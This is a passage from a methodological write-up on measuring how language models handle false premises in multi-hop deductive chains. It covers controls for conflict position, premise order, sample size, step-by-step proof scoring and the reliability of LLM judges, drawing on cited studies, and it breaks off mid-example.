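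In their real-world illustrations, the question "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?" changes the first hop. "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" changes the second, because the model first has to recall that the tower is in Paris.

Early in fine-tuning, the models learned to repeat whatever entity the premise named. This gave high accuracy on second-hop conflicts, where the named entity is always the answer (Italy, in the example). It didn't work for first-hop conflicts, where the named entity is only an intermediate step. The higher scores on second-hop conflicts came from this copying, so they aren't evidence that late conflicts are easier to reason through.

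The plant chain has the same weakness if the question is open-ended, such as "What is Fae?", because the false rule contains the answer. A yes-or-no question about plants reduces the problem if a distractor rule also mentions plants and gives the opposite answer. In the insect chain, the false rule doesn't mention the final category, so copying from it doesn't give the answer.

Another difference is that the models Yamin and colleagues tested had to retrieve the unchanged hop from memory, while the chains about Fae state every rule in the prompt. Their results therefore reflect both the difficulty of accepting a false premise and that of knowing when to go back to stored facts.

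### A false rule outside the chain

A false rule can affect a model even if the model doesn't need it. It might make the prompt look like fiction or a trick question, and change how the model treats all the other rules. An experiment should therefore include a version in which the gold chain is true and the false rule is a distractor.

For example, the gold chain could run from cats to mammals to vertebrates to animals, with "all spiders are birds" elsewhere in the prompt. Fae isn't a spider, so the rule never applies. The version with a false rule in the chain should then have a true distractor in the same place, such as "all spiders are arachnids". Both prompts now have the same number of rules and exactly one false rule. If A_on is accuracy with the false rule in the chain and A_off is accuracy with it outside the chain, the total loss splits into two parts:

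A_true − A_on = (A_true − A_off) + (A_off − A_on)

The first bracket measures the harm from having a false rule in the prompt. The second measures the additional harm from having to use that rule, and only this is evidence of trouble with the deduction itself.

The false distractor must be about as absurd as the false rule it replaces, and it must not apply to anything the model derives about Fae. "All cats are dogs" wouldn't work even if the gold chain didn't use it, because it would create a fork at the first hop. "All spiders are mammals" is a useful intermediate version because it mentions a category from the chain but doesn't apply to Fae. If this rule does more harm than the one about birds, the cause may be that it makes a false claim about a relevant category.

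An irrelevant premise can hurt a model's performance. Yamin and colleagues' small models never did well on questions with unrelated premises, even though a third of their fine-tuning examples were of this kind. In a separate test with questions about cause and effect, OpenAI's GPT-5 was nearly perfect when the premise was irrelevant. The size of the first bracket therefore depends heavily on the model, so the experimenter has to measure it for each one.

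*CRiT-QA* instead adds whole distractor chains that branch off the correct path at different hops, with four chains for a four-hop question. These chains lowered the exact-match score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.9% to 47.7% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 24.8% to 19.3%. Because every question includes all of its distractor chains at once, the scores don't show whether a chain that branches off early does more harm than one that branches off late. An experimenter could test this by adding the chains one at a time.

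### Position in the proof and position in the prompt

A rule has a place in the proof and a place in the prompt, and models are sensitive to both. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave models the same logic problems with the rules in different orders. They described each order with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of rules:

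τ = (pairs in proof order − pairs in reverse order) / (all pairs)

The value of τ is 1 when the prompt lists the rules in the order the proof uses them, −1 when it lists them in reverse, and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated. On problems that needed 12 rules and had no distractors, GPT-4-turbo wrote a fully valid proof 96.5% of the time at τ = 1 and between 76% and 84.5% in the other orders. Google's PaLM 2-L fell from 88% at τ = 1 to 57.5% at τ = −1. Adding distractor rules increased the effect of order. Invented facts were usually the most common error. The models tended to use the rules in the order they appeared, and when the next rule didn't yet apply, they sometimes made up the fact it needed.

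*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found order effects even in arguments with only two premises. On one type of argument, putting the more specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. All of these models are now old, and the best current ones may be less sensitive to order. Still, an effect that can change direction between models is hard to correct for afterwards, so it is better to balance premise order in the design.

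Balancing τ does not balance where the false rule appears in the prompt. If three rules are numbered by their place in the proof, the orders 1-3-2 and 2-1-3 both have τ = 1/3, but rule 1 comes first in one and second in the other. Using all six orders equally often gives an average τ of zero and puts each rule in each place the same number of times. With distractors there are too many orders to use them all, but the experimenter can still put the false rule near the beginning, middle and end of the prompt equally often for each position it can have in the proof.

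Checking what else changes with the false rule matters more when models reason without writing steps. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) describes models trained to solve arithmetic problems this way. Their accuracy was nearly perfect when the premises were in a fixed order, but they got only about 40% of five-step problems right when the premises were shuffled.

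Order can also affect hidden states when the answer doesn't change. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small open models 100 chained number problems, each in the same 50 orders. Tao measured how far apart the average hidden states for different orders were, relative to the variation among problems that shared an order. More accurate models separated the orders more clearly, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86 between accuracy and separation. The correlation was weaker for three-step problems and no longer statistically significant there after Tao controlled for model size. Because hidden states can reflect order, a probe trained to detect late conflicts could instead learn to detect the order of the rules if those conflicts always come near the end of the prompt.

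### Matching the words

The insect chain uses "arthropods" and "invertebrates" where the dog chain uses "mammals" and "vertebrates". The insect chain's words are rarer, so a model may have seen them in fewer contexts or may have to process them as more tokens. Either difference could lower the model's score on the insect chain.

Swapping the given fact, as with the cat and the rabbit, is the strongest control because the same words then appear in every condition. When that isn't possible, the experimenter can choose categories whose names have similar token counts and similar frequencies in a large collection of text. Matching matters most for the words in the false rule and the conclusion. Pairs of words also have to be matched, since "cats" and "dogs" occur together far more often than "cats" and "insects", and a model might continue more easily from "all cats are dogs" for that reason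 alone.

It is safer to negate half the rules in each condition than to negate a rule in only one. For example, if an experimenter wrote the last insect rule as "no arthropod is a vertebrate", the questions for both chains would be about vertebrates, but the conditions would now differ in whether they contain a negation.

### Breaking a link

To check whether a model followed a chain with a believable conclusion, the experimenter can remove one link so that the conclusion no longer follows, and see whether the answer changes.

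The experimenter should remove a true rule, so that the false rule stays in both versions. In the dog chain, the experimenter can replace "all dogs are mammals" with "all foxes are mammals". This changes only one word of the prompt, but the chain now stops at "Fae is a dog". The correct answer to "Is Fae a vertebrate?" becomes "unknown", so every condition has to offer "unknown" as an answer.

A model might answer yes to 95% of the complete dog chains and 90% of the broken ones. Its accuracy on the complete chains is high, but removing the rule lowers its rate of yes answers by only 5 percentage points. Most of the time, it either answers from world knowledge or supplies the missing rule itself. If it answered yes to only 10% of the broken chains, its answers would clearly depend on the chain.

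*Clause-Factored Bilateral State Grounding and Scoped Passivity for Counterfactual Open-World Deductive Reasoning* uses a related design.

That 2026 paper has 200 sets of three problems that share a query but differ in their premises, so that the query is true in one, false in another and unknown in the third. A model counts as consistent on a set only if it gets all three right, so always answering "unknown" scores zero. A belief experiment could similarly give credit only when a model gets both the complete chain and its broken version right.

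### Checking that the model holds the belief

A false rule creates a conflict only if the model believes the rule is false. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as known if the correct answer is the most common of ten sampled answers, and the same check would work here. The carnivore chain needs two questions: "Is every vertebrate a carnivore?" and "Fae is a cat. Is Fae a carnivore?" The model should answer no to the first and yes to the second.

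The measured effect of a belief conflict shrinks if the model doesn't hold the relevant belief in some of the problems. Suppose a conflict lowers accuracy by 10 points when the model holds the belief and has no effect when it doesn't. If the model lacks the belief in 5% of the early problems and 30% of the late ones, the measured losses will be 9.5 and 7 points. The early conflict will then look more harmful even though position made no difference. To avoid this, the experimenter can drop every matched pair in which either version fails the belief check.

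Beliefs also vary in strength. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes about 10,000 false facts, each with a true counterpart. The categories include "egregious" facts, which contradict strong world knowledge, and "subtle" ones, which are false but plausible. By that standard, "all cats are insects" is egregious and "all vertebrates are carnivores" is closer to subtle. False rules placed early and late in the chain should include the same mix of the two.

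### How many problems the design needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for this kind of test. If a model answers a proportion p of n independent problems correctly, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 problems in a cell (one combination of conditions) and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two cells with separate problems is √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5 points. Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error.

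| What the experimenter estimates | Standard error | 95% margin | True effect detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in one cell | 2.5 | ±4.9 | – |
| Difference between two cells, separate problems | 3.5 | ±6.9 | 9.9 |
| Difference between two cells, matched problems with a correlation of 0.5 | 2.5 | ±4.9 | 7.0 |
| Difference between two differences, separate problems | 5.0 | ±9.8 | 14.0 |

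The last column is the one to use for planning. If the true difference is 7 points, an experiment with a 7-point margin will miss it about half the time, because the measured difference will fall below 7 that often. An effect must be 2.8 standard errors in size to be detected 80% of the time.

The bottom row applies to questions such as whether an unbelievable ending does more harm after an early false rule than after a late one. Answering such a question means comparing two differences, so four cells contribute error. Reducing the margin of error to 7 points would take about 800 problems per cell.

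Matching the two versions of a problem is an easier way to gain precision. If they share names, distractors and rule order, they will often be hard or easy together, and subtracting one score from the other removes some of that variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that for many tests, the variance of the difference between two models on the same questions is about equal to the variance of one model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' scores. A belief experiment compares two versions of a problem rather than two models, so the correlation may differ, and a pilot study should measure it first.

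Asking each question several times also reduces variance, because models can give different answers to the same prompt. In an example from Miller in which difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, since the rest comes from the choice of questions. Similarly, the six orders of one problem make the estimate for that problem more precise, but they don't count as six independent problems.

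This matters because belief experiments tend to reuse a few categories. All 1,800 CounterLogic problems come from ten sets of nested categories, such as siameses, cats and felines. When problems come in groups, Miller found that the correct standard error can be more than three times the simple one. The usual approximation for the effective number of problems is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of problems per set and ρ is the correlation between scores within a set. With 400 problems from ten sets and ρ = 0.1, n_eff is only about 82, and the margin for one cell grows from 5 points to 11. With 100 sets, it is less than 6.

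A full design with the three matched pairs would look like this:

| Part of the design | Cells | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Six chains, with the false rule at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt | 18 | 7,200 |
| True chain with a false distractor, in the same three places | 3 | 1,200 |
| Broken version of each of the six chains | 6 | 2,400 |
| Chain with only true rules, and chain with invented names | 2 | 800 |
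| **Total** | **29** | **11,600** |

With four answers per prompt, that is 46,400 responses per model, plus the belief checks. If the experimenter only wants to balance the false rule's place in the prompt, not measure its effect, the three places can share the same 400 problems. This reduces the total to 15 cells and 6,000 prompts.

Finding 100 sets of categories that allow all six chains, with matched words and beliefs the model holds, is likely to take much more work than running the models. Joishy and colleagues tested 11 models on six datasets for about $2,000 in OpenAI credits, most of which went on one reasoning model, and about $83 in fees for models from other companies. A smaller first experiment could use only the pair that moves the conflict from hop 1 to hop 2, their broken versions, a false distractor and a chain with only true rules. These six cells would require 2,400 prompts.

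## Scoring each written step and finding the first departure

Even the smaller experiment, with 2,400 prompts, would produce too many written chains to check by hand. A program can do most of the checking as long as the model's sentences resemble those in the prompt. Saparov and He wrote such a checker for PrOntoQA. Its categories are a good starting point for scoring conflict chains, but the metric they recommend needs to change.

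### Translating the chain back into logic

PrOntoQA uses a small grammar to turn logical formulas into sentences, and the checker runs that grammar in reverse. "Fae is a cat" becomes cat(fae), and "every cat is a bird" becomes ∀x(cat(x) → bird(x)). Each sentence has only one possible reading, so the translation is reliable. The checker then works as follows:

1. It translates the prompt, the gold chain and the model's chain into formulas.
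2. It takes the model's sentences in order and tries to prove each one from the prompt and the sentences it has already accepted. To prove "Fae is a vertebrate", it finds a rule that ends in "vertebrate", tries to prove that rule's condition, and continues backwards until it reaches the given fact. To prove a general statement such as "cats are vertebrates", it looks for a series of rules leading from cats to vertebrates.
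3. If it finds a proof, it accepts the sentence and notes which premises the proof used and how many deductions it took. Sentences that it can't prove or can't translate count as errors.
4. At the end, it checks whether the gold conclusion is among the accepted sentences.

Saparov and He classify each step with three tests. Their example is the earlier problem of proving that Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous. The problem's rules also state that carnivores are mammals.

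- **Validity:** does the step follow from what came before? "Every carnivore is a cat" doesn't, because it reverses a rule. A step is strictly valid if it needs only the kind of deduction in the gold chain, which here is modus ponens. It is broadly valid if it needs a stronger method, such as combining two rules into "cats are mammals".
- **Atomicity:** does the step take exactly one deduction? Going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" doesn't, because it skips "Fae is a carnivore".
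- **Utility:** does the step stay on the gold chain? Going from "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a mammal" is valid and atomic, but it doesn't help to show that Fae is not herbivorous. Saparov and He call a step misleading if its premises belong to the gold chain and its conclusion doesn't.

A step that passes all three tests in their strictest form is canonical.

The atomicity test is strict because it counts quoting a rule as a separate step. "Fae is a cat. Fae is a carnivore" is non-atomic just because it omits "cats are carnivores." For conflict chains, comparing only the derived statements makes more sense. A model that writes "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a bird" has almost certainly used the false rule, since its knowledge of cats would not support that conclusion.

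### Four ways to count a proof as correct

A proof is correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion. Saparov and He define four versions of proof accuracy, which differ in the steps they accept:

| Metric | Canonical steps | Skipped hops | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Yes | No | No |
| Skip | Yes | Yes | No |
| Broad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Valid | Yes | Yes | Yes |

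They compared each metric with the percentage of correct answers in 48 experiments. Strict accuracy matched this percentage poorly and valid accuracy matched it best, so they recommend valid accuracy as the measure of reasoning ability.

Only one path has to exist, so a correct proof can contain invalid steps. This is reasonable for stray mistakes, since a model that writes "every carnivore is a cat" and never uses it may still have proved its conclusion.

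In an intermediate conflict, however, this leniency can hide the error the experiment is looking for. Suppose a model responds to the chain in which all cats are birds by writing:

> Fae is a cat. Cats are mammals. Fae is a mammal. Mammals are vertebrates. Fae is a vertebrate. Vertebrates are animals. Fae is an animal.

The three sentences about mammals are invalid because the prompt has no rule about mammals. But when the checker reaches "Fae is a vertebrate", it searches the prompt for a proof and finds one through birds, so it accepts the sentence as a skipped hop. The whole proof then counts as correct under both skip and valid accuracy, even though the model never used the false rule.

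This isn't possible when the conflict is at the final conclusion. If the last rule is "all vertebrates are plants" and the model replaces it with something true, "Fae is a plant" never appears and the proof fails on all four metrics. A model that replaced every false rule with a true one could therefore score 100% on intermediate conflicts and 0% on final ones, entirely because of how the proofs are scored.

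Strict accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't count the jump to "Fae is a vertebrate" as valid. It should be the main metric for conflict chains, without the requirement that models quote the rules. Valid combinations of rules need a separate category because they do use the false rule.

### Why the first departure matters most

The first departure is the first place where a model's derived statements stop matching the gold chain. Saparov and He looked for the first non-canonical step in each incorrect proof. For conflict chains, checking every proof is better, because a model can depart from the gold chain and still reach the correct answer.

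Steps after the first error are harder to mark. In the chain about mammals, "Fae is a vertebrate" follows from the prompt, but the model reached it from a statement that doesn't. PrOntoQA's checker accepts it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check mathematical solutions, would mark it wrong, as it does every step derived from a mistake. *ProcessBench* (2024) asks only for the earliest error, on the grounds that the correctness of later steps can be ambiguous.

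If each later wrong step counts as a separate error, an early conflict will appear to cause more errors simply because more steps follow it. In a five-hop chain, one failure at hop 1 could produce five wrong steps, while a failure at hop 5 could produce only one. In their tests of multi-step reasoning with updated facts, Feng and colleagues count the first required fact missing from a model's reasoning as a direct failure and any later missing facts as error propagation. An experiment on conflict position should compare direct failures.

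### Outcomes in a conflict chain

PrOntoQA's step types don't distinguish all the ways a model can respond to a false rule. The table gives a sample transcript for each outcome, with the first departure in bold. The reversal transcript uses the final conflict (all vertebrates are plants), and the others use the intermediate conflict (all cats are birds).

| Outcome | Sample transcript | Marks |
|---|---|---|
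| Replacement | Fae is a cat. **Cats are mammals, so Fae is a mammal.** Mammals are vertebrates, so Fae is a vertebrate. Vertebrates are animals, so Fae is an animal. Yes. | Hop 1 invalid; answer correct |
| Jump | Fae is a cat, **so Fae is a vertebrate.** Vertebrates are animals, so Fae is an animal. Yes. | Hop 1 missing; answer correct |
| Recovery | Fae is a cat. **Cats are mammals, so Fae is a mammal.** But I was told that cats are birds, so Fae is a bird. Birds are vertebrates, so Fae is a vertebrate. Vertebrates are animals, so Fae is an animal. Yes. | Hop 1 invalid, then corrected; answer correct |
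| Reversal | Fae is a cat, so Fae is a mammal. Mammals are vertebrates, so Fae is a vertebrate. Vertebrates are plants, so Fae is a plant. **But cats are not plants, so no.** | All hops correct; answer wrong |
| Refusal | Fae is a cat. **Cats are not birds, so I can't answer this.** | Stops at hop 1; no answer |
| Remark only | Cats are not really birds, but by these rules Fae is a bird. Birds are vertebrates, so Fae is a vertebrate. Vertebrates are animals, so Fae is an animal. Yes. | All hops correct; answer correct; remark noted |

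A scorer can assign these outcomes with five rules:

1. **Find the first departure.** Compare the derived statements with the gold chain in order, and record the hop where they first differ.
2. **Classify it.** If the model used a true rule that isn't in the prompt, it is a replacement. If it went straight to a later gold statement, it is a jump. If it followed a rule in the prompt that leads away from the goal, it took a wrong turn at a fork, which may have nothing to do with belief.
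3. **Check whether the model went back.** Count a recovery only if the model later writes the statement it missed and continues the chain from there.
4. **Compare the answer with the last derived statement.** If the model proved the conclusion and then gave the opposite answer, it is a reversal.
5. **Note refusals and remarks.** If the model stopped because it objected to a premise, it is a refusal. If it objected and carried on, record the remark alongside whatever else it did.

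The second rule needs an exception for valid combinations of rules, which can leave out "Fae is a bird" without any error.

A model that jumps over a hop may have used world knowledge as a shortcut, or it may have applied the false rule without writing the result. The broken version of the problem, which is missing one true rule, helps distinguish these possibilities.

The third rule is stricter than the one Saparov and He used to study how models return after a misleading step. They counted the steps until the model wrote any step from the gold proof. By that standard, the replacement in the table would also count as a recovery, because "Fae is a vertebrate" is on the gold chain. The model rejoins the chain there only because birds and mammals are both vertebrates.

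A reversal can also look like a failure at the last hop, since both end in "no", but in a reversal the model first writes "Fae is a plant". If the model instead goes from "Fae is a vertebrate" to "vertebrates are not plants, so no", it has replaced the final rule and never completed the deduction.

Remarks need a separate label because they can accompany any outcome. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), a study of how openly models deal with conflicting knowledge, similarly uses an AI judge to mark each behaviour on a list as present or absent, so one response can show several. Where a model's reasoning is visible, the judge scores it separately from the final response. The same separation would be useful for conflict chains, because a model's reasoning might contain an objection to the false rule that its answer leaves out.

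### What to expect if hops fail independently

Before interpreting a position effect, it helps to know what would happen if position made no difference. Suppose a model completes an ordinary hop 98% of the time and the conflicting hop 80% of the time, and that success at one hop doesn't affect the next. The probability that it completes a five-hop proof is

0.98⁴ × 0.80 ≈ 0.738

or about 74%. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the result is the same wherever the conflict is.

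The number of first departures at the conflicting hop changes with that hop's position, because some chains fail before they reach it. The table also includes a weaker model that completes only 90% of ordinary hops.

| Position of the conflict | First departures there, 98% model | First departures there, 90% model |
|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 | 20.0% of all chains | 20.0% |
| Hop 3 | 19.2% | 16.2% |
| Hop 5 | 18.4% | 13.1% |

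For the weaker model, the late conflict appears much less harmful than the early one, although the false rule is equally hard in both places. To correct for this, the experimenter should divide failures at the conflicting hop by the number of chains still correct when they reached it, which gives 20% in every row.

If the completion rate still depends on position, something must violate the assumptions. The false rule may be harder to accept at some hops than at others, perhaps because the model has already written several true statements. Or the model may be able to recover. Suppose that after failing at hop 1, it has a 10% chance at each of the four remaining hops of noticing the mistake and going back. The chance that it eventually corrects the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%, which raises the completion rate to

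0.98⁴ × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.34) ≈ 0.80

A conflict at hop 5 leaves no later hops for recovery, so the rate there stays at 74%. Recovery alone would produce a position effect of about six percentage points.

Answer accuracy behaves very differently from proof accuracy. Suppose that 90% of failed proofs end in the believable answer and the other 10% end without an answer. In an intermediate conflict, the believable answer is correct, so accuracy is

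0.738 + 0.262 × 0.90 ≈ 0.974

When the conflict is at the final conclusion, the believable answer is wrong, so the model answers correctly only if it completes the proof, and its accuracy is 74%. Accuracy differs by almost 24 points between the two conditions, even though the model is equally good at the deduction in both.

Feng and colleagues found a gap of about the same size between answers and reasoning. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the facts it was missing for a set of multi-step questions based on Wikidata, a public database. It answered 93.7% correctly, but only 70.8% of its responses had both a correct answer and reasoning that contained every required fact. They point out that a model can use an outdated fact and still be right by coincidence, much as "Fae is a mammal" can lead to the correct answer. For example, a former president's spouse might have been born in the same place as the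 current president's spouse.

If every failed proof ends in either yes or no, there is a simple check on the step scores. Let s be the proportion of completed proofs and b the proportion of failed proofs that end in the believable answer. Then

A_intermediate = s + (1 − s)b

A_final = s + (1 − s)(1 − b)

Adding these gives s = A_intermediate + A_final − 1. For example, accuracies of 97.4% and 76.4% give an s of 73.8%. This assumes that s and b are the same in both conditions and that the model never reverses its answer after a completed proof. If the step scores give a very different value of s, either the scoring or one of these assumptions is wrong.

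### Scoring free-form reasoning

PrOntoQA's parser works when a model imitates the worked examples in its prompt, but reasoning models often write more freely. A sentence such as "Wait, cats aren't birds, but I'll go with it" doesn't fit the grammar, so the parser marks it as an error.

One alternative is to ask another language model to judge each step. Another is to have the language model only translate each step into logic and let a theorem prover check it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, compared both methods with human judgments of logical proofs:

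| Method | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking as judge | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as translator, with prover | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, with prover | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The same DeepSeek model was far more reliable as a translator than as a judge, even though the judges had a reference solution and the translators didn't. Wu and colleagues describe two kinds of error by judges. In one case, judges accepted a step that left out a necessary rule, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves. In another, a judge rejected a valid step that combined several deductions. In a conflict chain, the first kind of error might lead a judge to accept "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a mammal", and the second might lead it to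 reject a legitimate combination of rules.

Their system also solves the problem with PrOntoQA's lenient metrics. It checks each step against the premises the model cites, then checks whether the given premises the model used are enough to prove the conclusion. A chain that goes through mammals would fail. *LogicTrack* (2026) also translates and checks each step, but it is designed to improve the reasoning as well as score it, so it backtracks at the first step that fails.

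The high agreement for translators may not carry over fully to false rules. Wu and colleagues' problems describe coherent situations in fields such as medicine and law, so little in them would prompt a translator to change what a sentence meant. A translator might change the meaning of a false rule such as "all cats are birds".

#### Finding the faulty step

An experiment on conflict position also needs the judge to find the right hop. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems, typically 13 steps long, and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical version. They then gave three judges two tests. In the first, the judge saw the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to find the error.

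| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: detected the error | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single step: flagged a correct step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: found the exact step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: flagged a flawless solution | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

When the judges reported an error in a whole solution, they placed it an average of 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early. This might not matter much in a 13-step solution, but it could ruin a comparison between conflicts at hop 1 and hop 2. In the single-step test, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini also detected errors more often when the errors came later in the solution.

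A judge like this could create a position effect by itself. If a model fails at the conflicting hop 20% of the time in both positions, and the judge detects 80% of early failures and 95% of late ones, the measured failure rates will be 16% and 19%.

The judges were also too generous about missing steps. After Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the steps from the middle of the solutions, the judges still gave them average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. The reference score, from a model that could see which steps were missing, was about 2.2. A judge with this weakness would overlook jumps in a conflict chain.

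These were 2025 models working on mathematics, and newer judges may do better. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports higher agreement on a more specific task. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, decided whether solutions met 664 specific criteria and which step was responsible for each. It agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of the criteria. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.76:

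κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When both named a step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time.

The gold chain in a synthetic problem specifies what each hop should produce, so the judge doesn't have to search for an error. The experimenter can ask whether the model wrote that Fae is a bird, then whether it wrote that Fae is a vertebrate, and so on. Feng and colleagues ask a judge about each required fact, but their instructions count a fact as present even if the model first gets it wrong and later corrects it. That would group recoveries with chains that were correct throughout, so a conflict experiment should also ask whether the model wrote anything incompatible before stating the fact correctly.

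#### When the judge has beliefs too

A judge might mark "Fae is a bird" as wrong because it also believes that cats are not birds. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of error with short factual questions. They replaced the reference answer with a false one and asked judges to grade responses strictly against it.

On science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Reasoning before grading seemed to help, since the standard version of Qwen3-30B lost 49 points and the thinking version lost 14. The judges' most serious problem was rejecting responses that matched the false reference. The loss almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with what the judge already believed, which suggests that the judges' beliefs caused it. More detailed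 instructions did not solve the problem.

In a conflict experiment, an older judge could therefore reproduce the content effect it is supposed to measure. Good writing can also mislead judges. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* found that fluent reasoning easily swayed weak judges, and that well-written but misleading chains could still fool strong ones.

Replacing the category names with invented words before the judge sees the prompt and transcript prevents it from relying on general knowledge. A separate judge can check the original text for remarks about false premises.

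The experimenter should also measure the judge's errors directly. A program can write correct chains in the model's style, plant a replacement or a jump at a known hop, and record how often the judge notices. If the judge detects a proportion d of real failures and wrongly flags a proportion f of correct hops, then a true failure rate t produces a measured rate of

m = dt + f(1 − t)

and solving for t gives

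t = (m − f) / (d − f)

With o4-mini's single-step rates of 92% and 10.4%, a true failure rate of 20% would appear as about 27%. Because d and f can vary with position, the experimenter needs to estimate them separately for each hop and each type of conflict.

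## Whether models fail when a rule contradicts what they know

Language models released up to 2024 did clearly worse when premises contradicted facts learned in training. By 2025, the strongest models had almost closed the gap on short problems that state every premise, but some still failed when they had to combine a false premise with facts learned in training. It is much less clear whether the conflict's position in the chain matters, because the experiments that varied it also changed something else.

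### True rules helped more than false rules hurt

Saparov and He tested models on their PrOntoQA problems with true, false and invented ontologies. InstructGPT did only slightly worse with false ontologies than with invented ones. It did much better with true ontologies, and its accuracy with them didn't fall when the chains grew from three hops to five. With invented ontologies, it gave a valid proof for only 54.5% of five-hop problems when the rules were ordered top-down.

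Most of the difference between true and false ontologies therefore came from true beliefs helping the model. Saparov and He concluded that the model used its background knowledge to skip hops, so extra hops hardly hurt its performance. It was also less likely to choose the wrong branch at a fork. The loss from false rules may be noise, since differences under about seven points in any one setting are within the margin of error.

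The loss is surprisingly small, given that nearly every rule in a false ontology is false. One possible reason is that the eight worked examples in each prompt came from the same type of ontology, so the model had already seen eight proofs that followed false rules. The results also don't show whether the position of a conflict matters, because the false rules fell at random hops and the conclusion could be true or false by chance.

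The same model lost much more accuracy in *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (Zhang, 2024), which tested it on 100 two-hop science questions with eight options each. One question asked which of the options are aquatic animals, and the prompt stated that all cnidarians are aquatic and that cnidarians include jellyfish. Zhang then replaced the correct answer in the supporting facts with a wrong option, which made each problem a final conflict. Accuracy fell from 97% to 75%, and in 20 of the 25 errors the model gave the original, true answer. Worked examples with false facts didn't help (74%), so they may not explain the small loss in PrOntoQA either.

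### CounterLogic and its 14-point gap

Joishy and colleagues built CounterLogic to test validity and belief separately. It has 1,800 problems, 200 for each of nine argument patterns, or schemas, such as modus ponens. Half of the arguments are valid, and half of the conclusions are believable. The sentences can be true ("all siameses are cats") or false ("some cats are not felines").

They tested 11 models, mostly from 2024, on CounterLogic and five other problem sets. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and told the models to ignore whether the premises were true. On arguments whose conclusions did follow, average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion was believable and 58% when it wasn't. The gap varied a great deal between problem sets:

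| Problem set | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Syllogisms | 95.7% | 68.5% | 27 |
| LogicBench | 81.5% | 63.7% | 18 |
| FOLIO | 88.5% | 73.1% | 15 |
| KNOT, implicit conflicts | 32.3% | 19.1% | 13 |
| CounterLogic | 75.6% | 71.3% | 4 |
| KNOT, explicit conflicts | 58.9% | 54.7% | 4 |

Only CounterLogic and Hierarchical Syllogisms came with belief labels. For the other four sets, Joishy and colleagues asked each model whether it believed the conclusion and sorted the problems by its answer, so the two groups could differ in difficulty as well as belief. The groups were also very uneven in size. KNOT had about 15 unbelievable answers for each believable one. The gaps on the two labelled sets, 27 points and 4 points, are more reliable.

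One pair of questions shows the effect. In the first question, one premise is that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, and the other is that some aircraft are not planes. It follows that some cars are not vehicles, but a small DeepSeek reasoning model repeatedly answered that there were no such cars. When Joishy and colleagues swapped "cars" and "vehicles", the correct conclusion became that some vehicles are not cars, and the model got it right.

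#### Which arguments caused the gap

The gap was minimal for modus ponens and for hypothetical syllogism, which combines two rules into one. It exceeded 30 points for two schemas that involve negation:

- **Disjunctive syllogism:** p or q; not p; so q.
- **Destructive dilemma:** if p then q; if r then s; either not q or not s; so either not p or not r.

Each schema has the same number of problems, so if two schemas had gaps above 30 points and the overall gap was 4, the other seven would have, on average, no gap or a slightly reversed one. This is hard to reconcile with Joishy and colleagues' description of the gap as universal across the schemas.

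Conflict may therefore not have a large effect on chains like the ones about Fae, because they use only modus ponens, where the 2024 models already performed well despite conflict. Negated rules such as "no mammal is a vertebrate" might produce more errors, although they aren't the same as either of the two difficult schemas.

#### Why the depth result doesn't test position

Joishy and colleagues also lengthened the arguments to as many as nine steps, but the gap didn't grow from the roughly six points they measured before adding any steps. They took this as evidence that models' failures don't come from losing track of long deductions.

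The method starts with a conditional such as "if p, then q" and inserts new statements between p and q. For example, the original conditional might be:

> If all siameses are cats, then all cats are siameses.

Adding one true statement turns it into two links:
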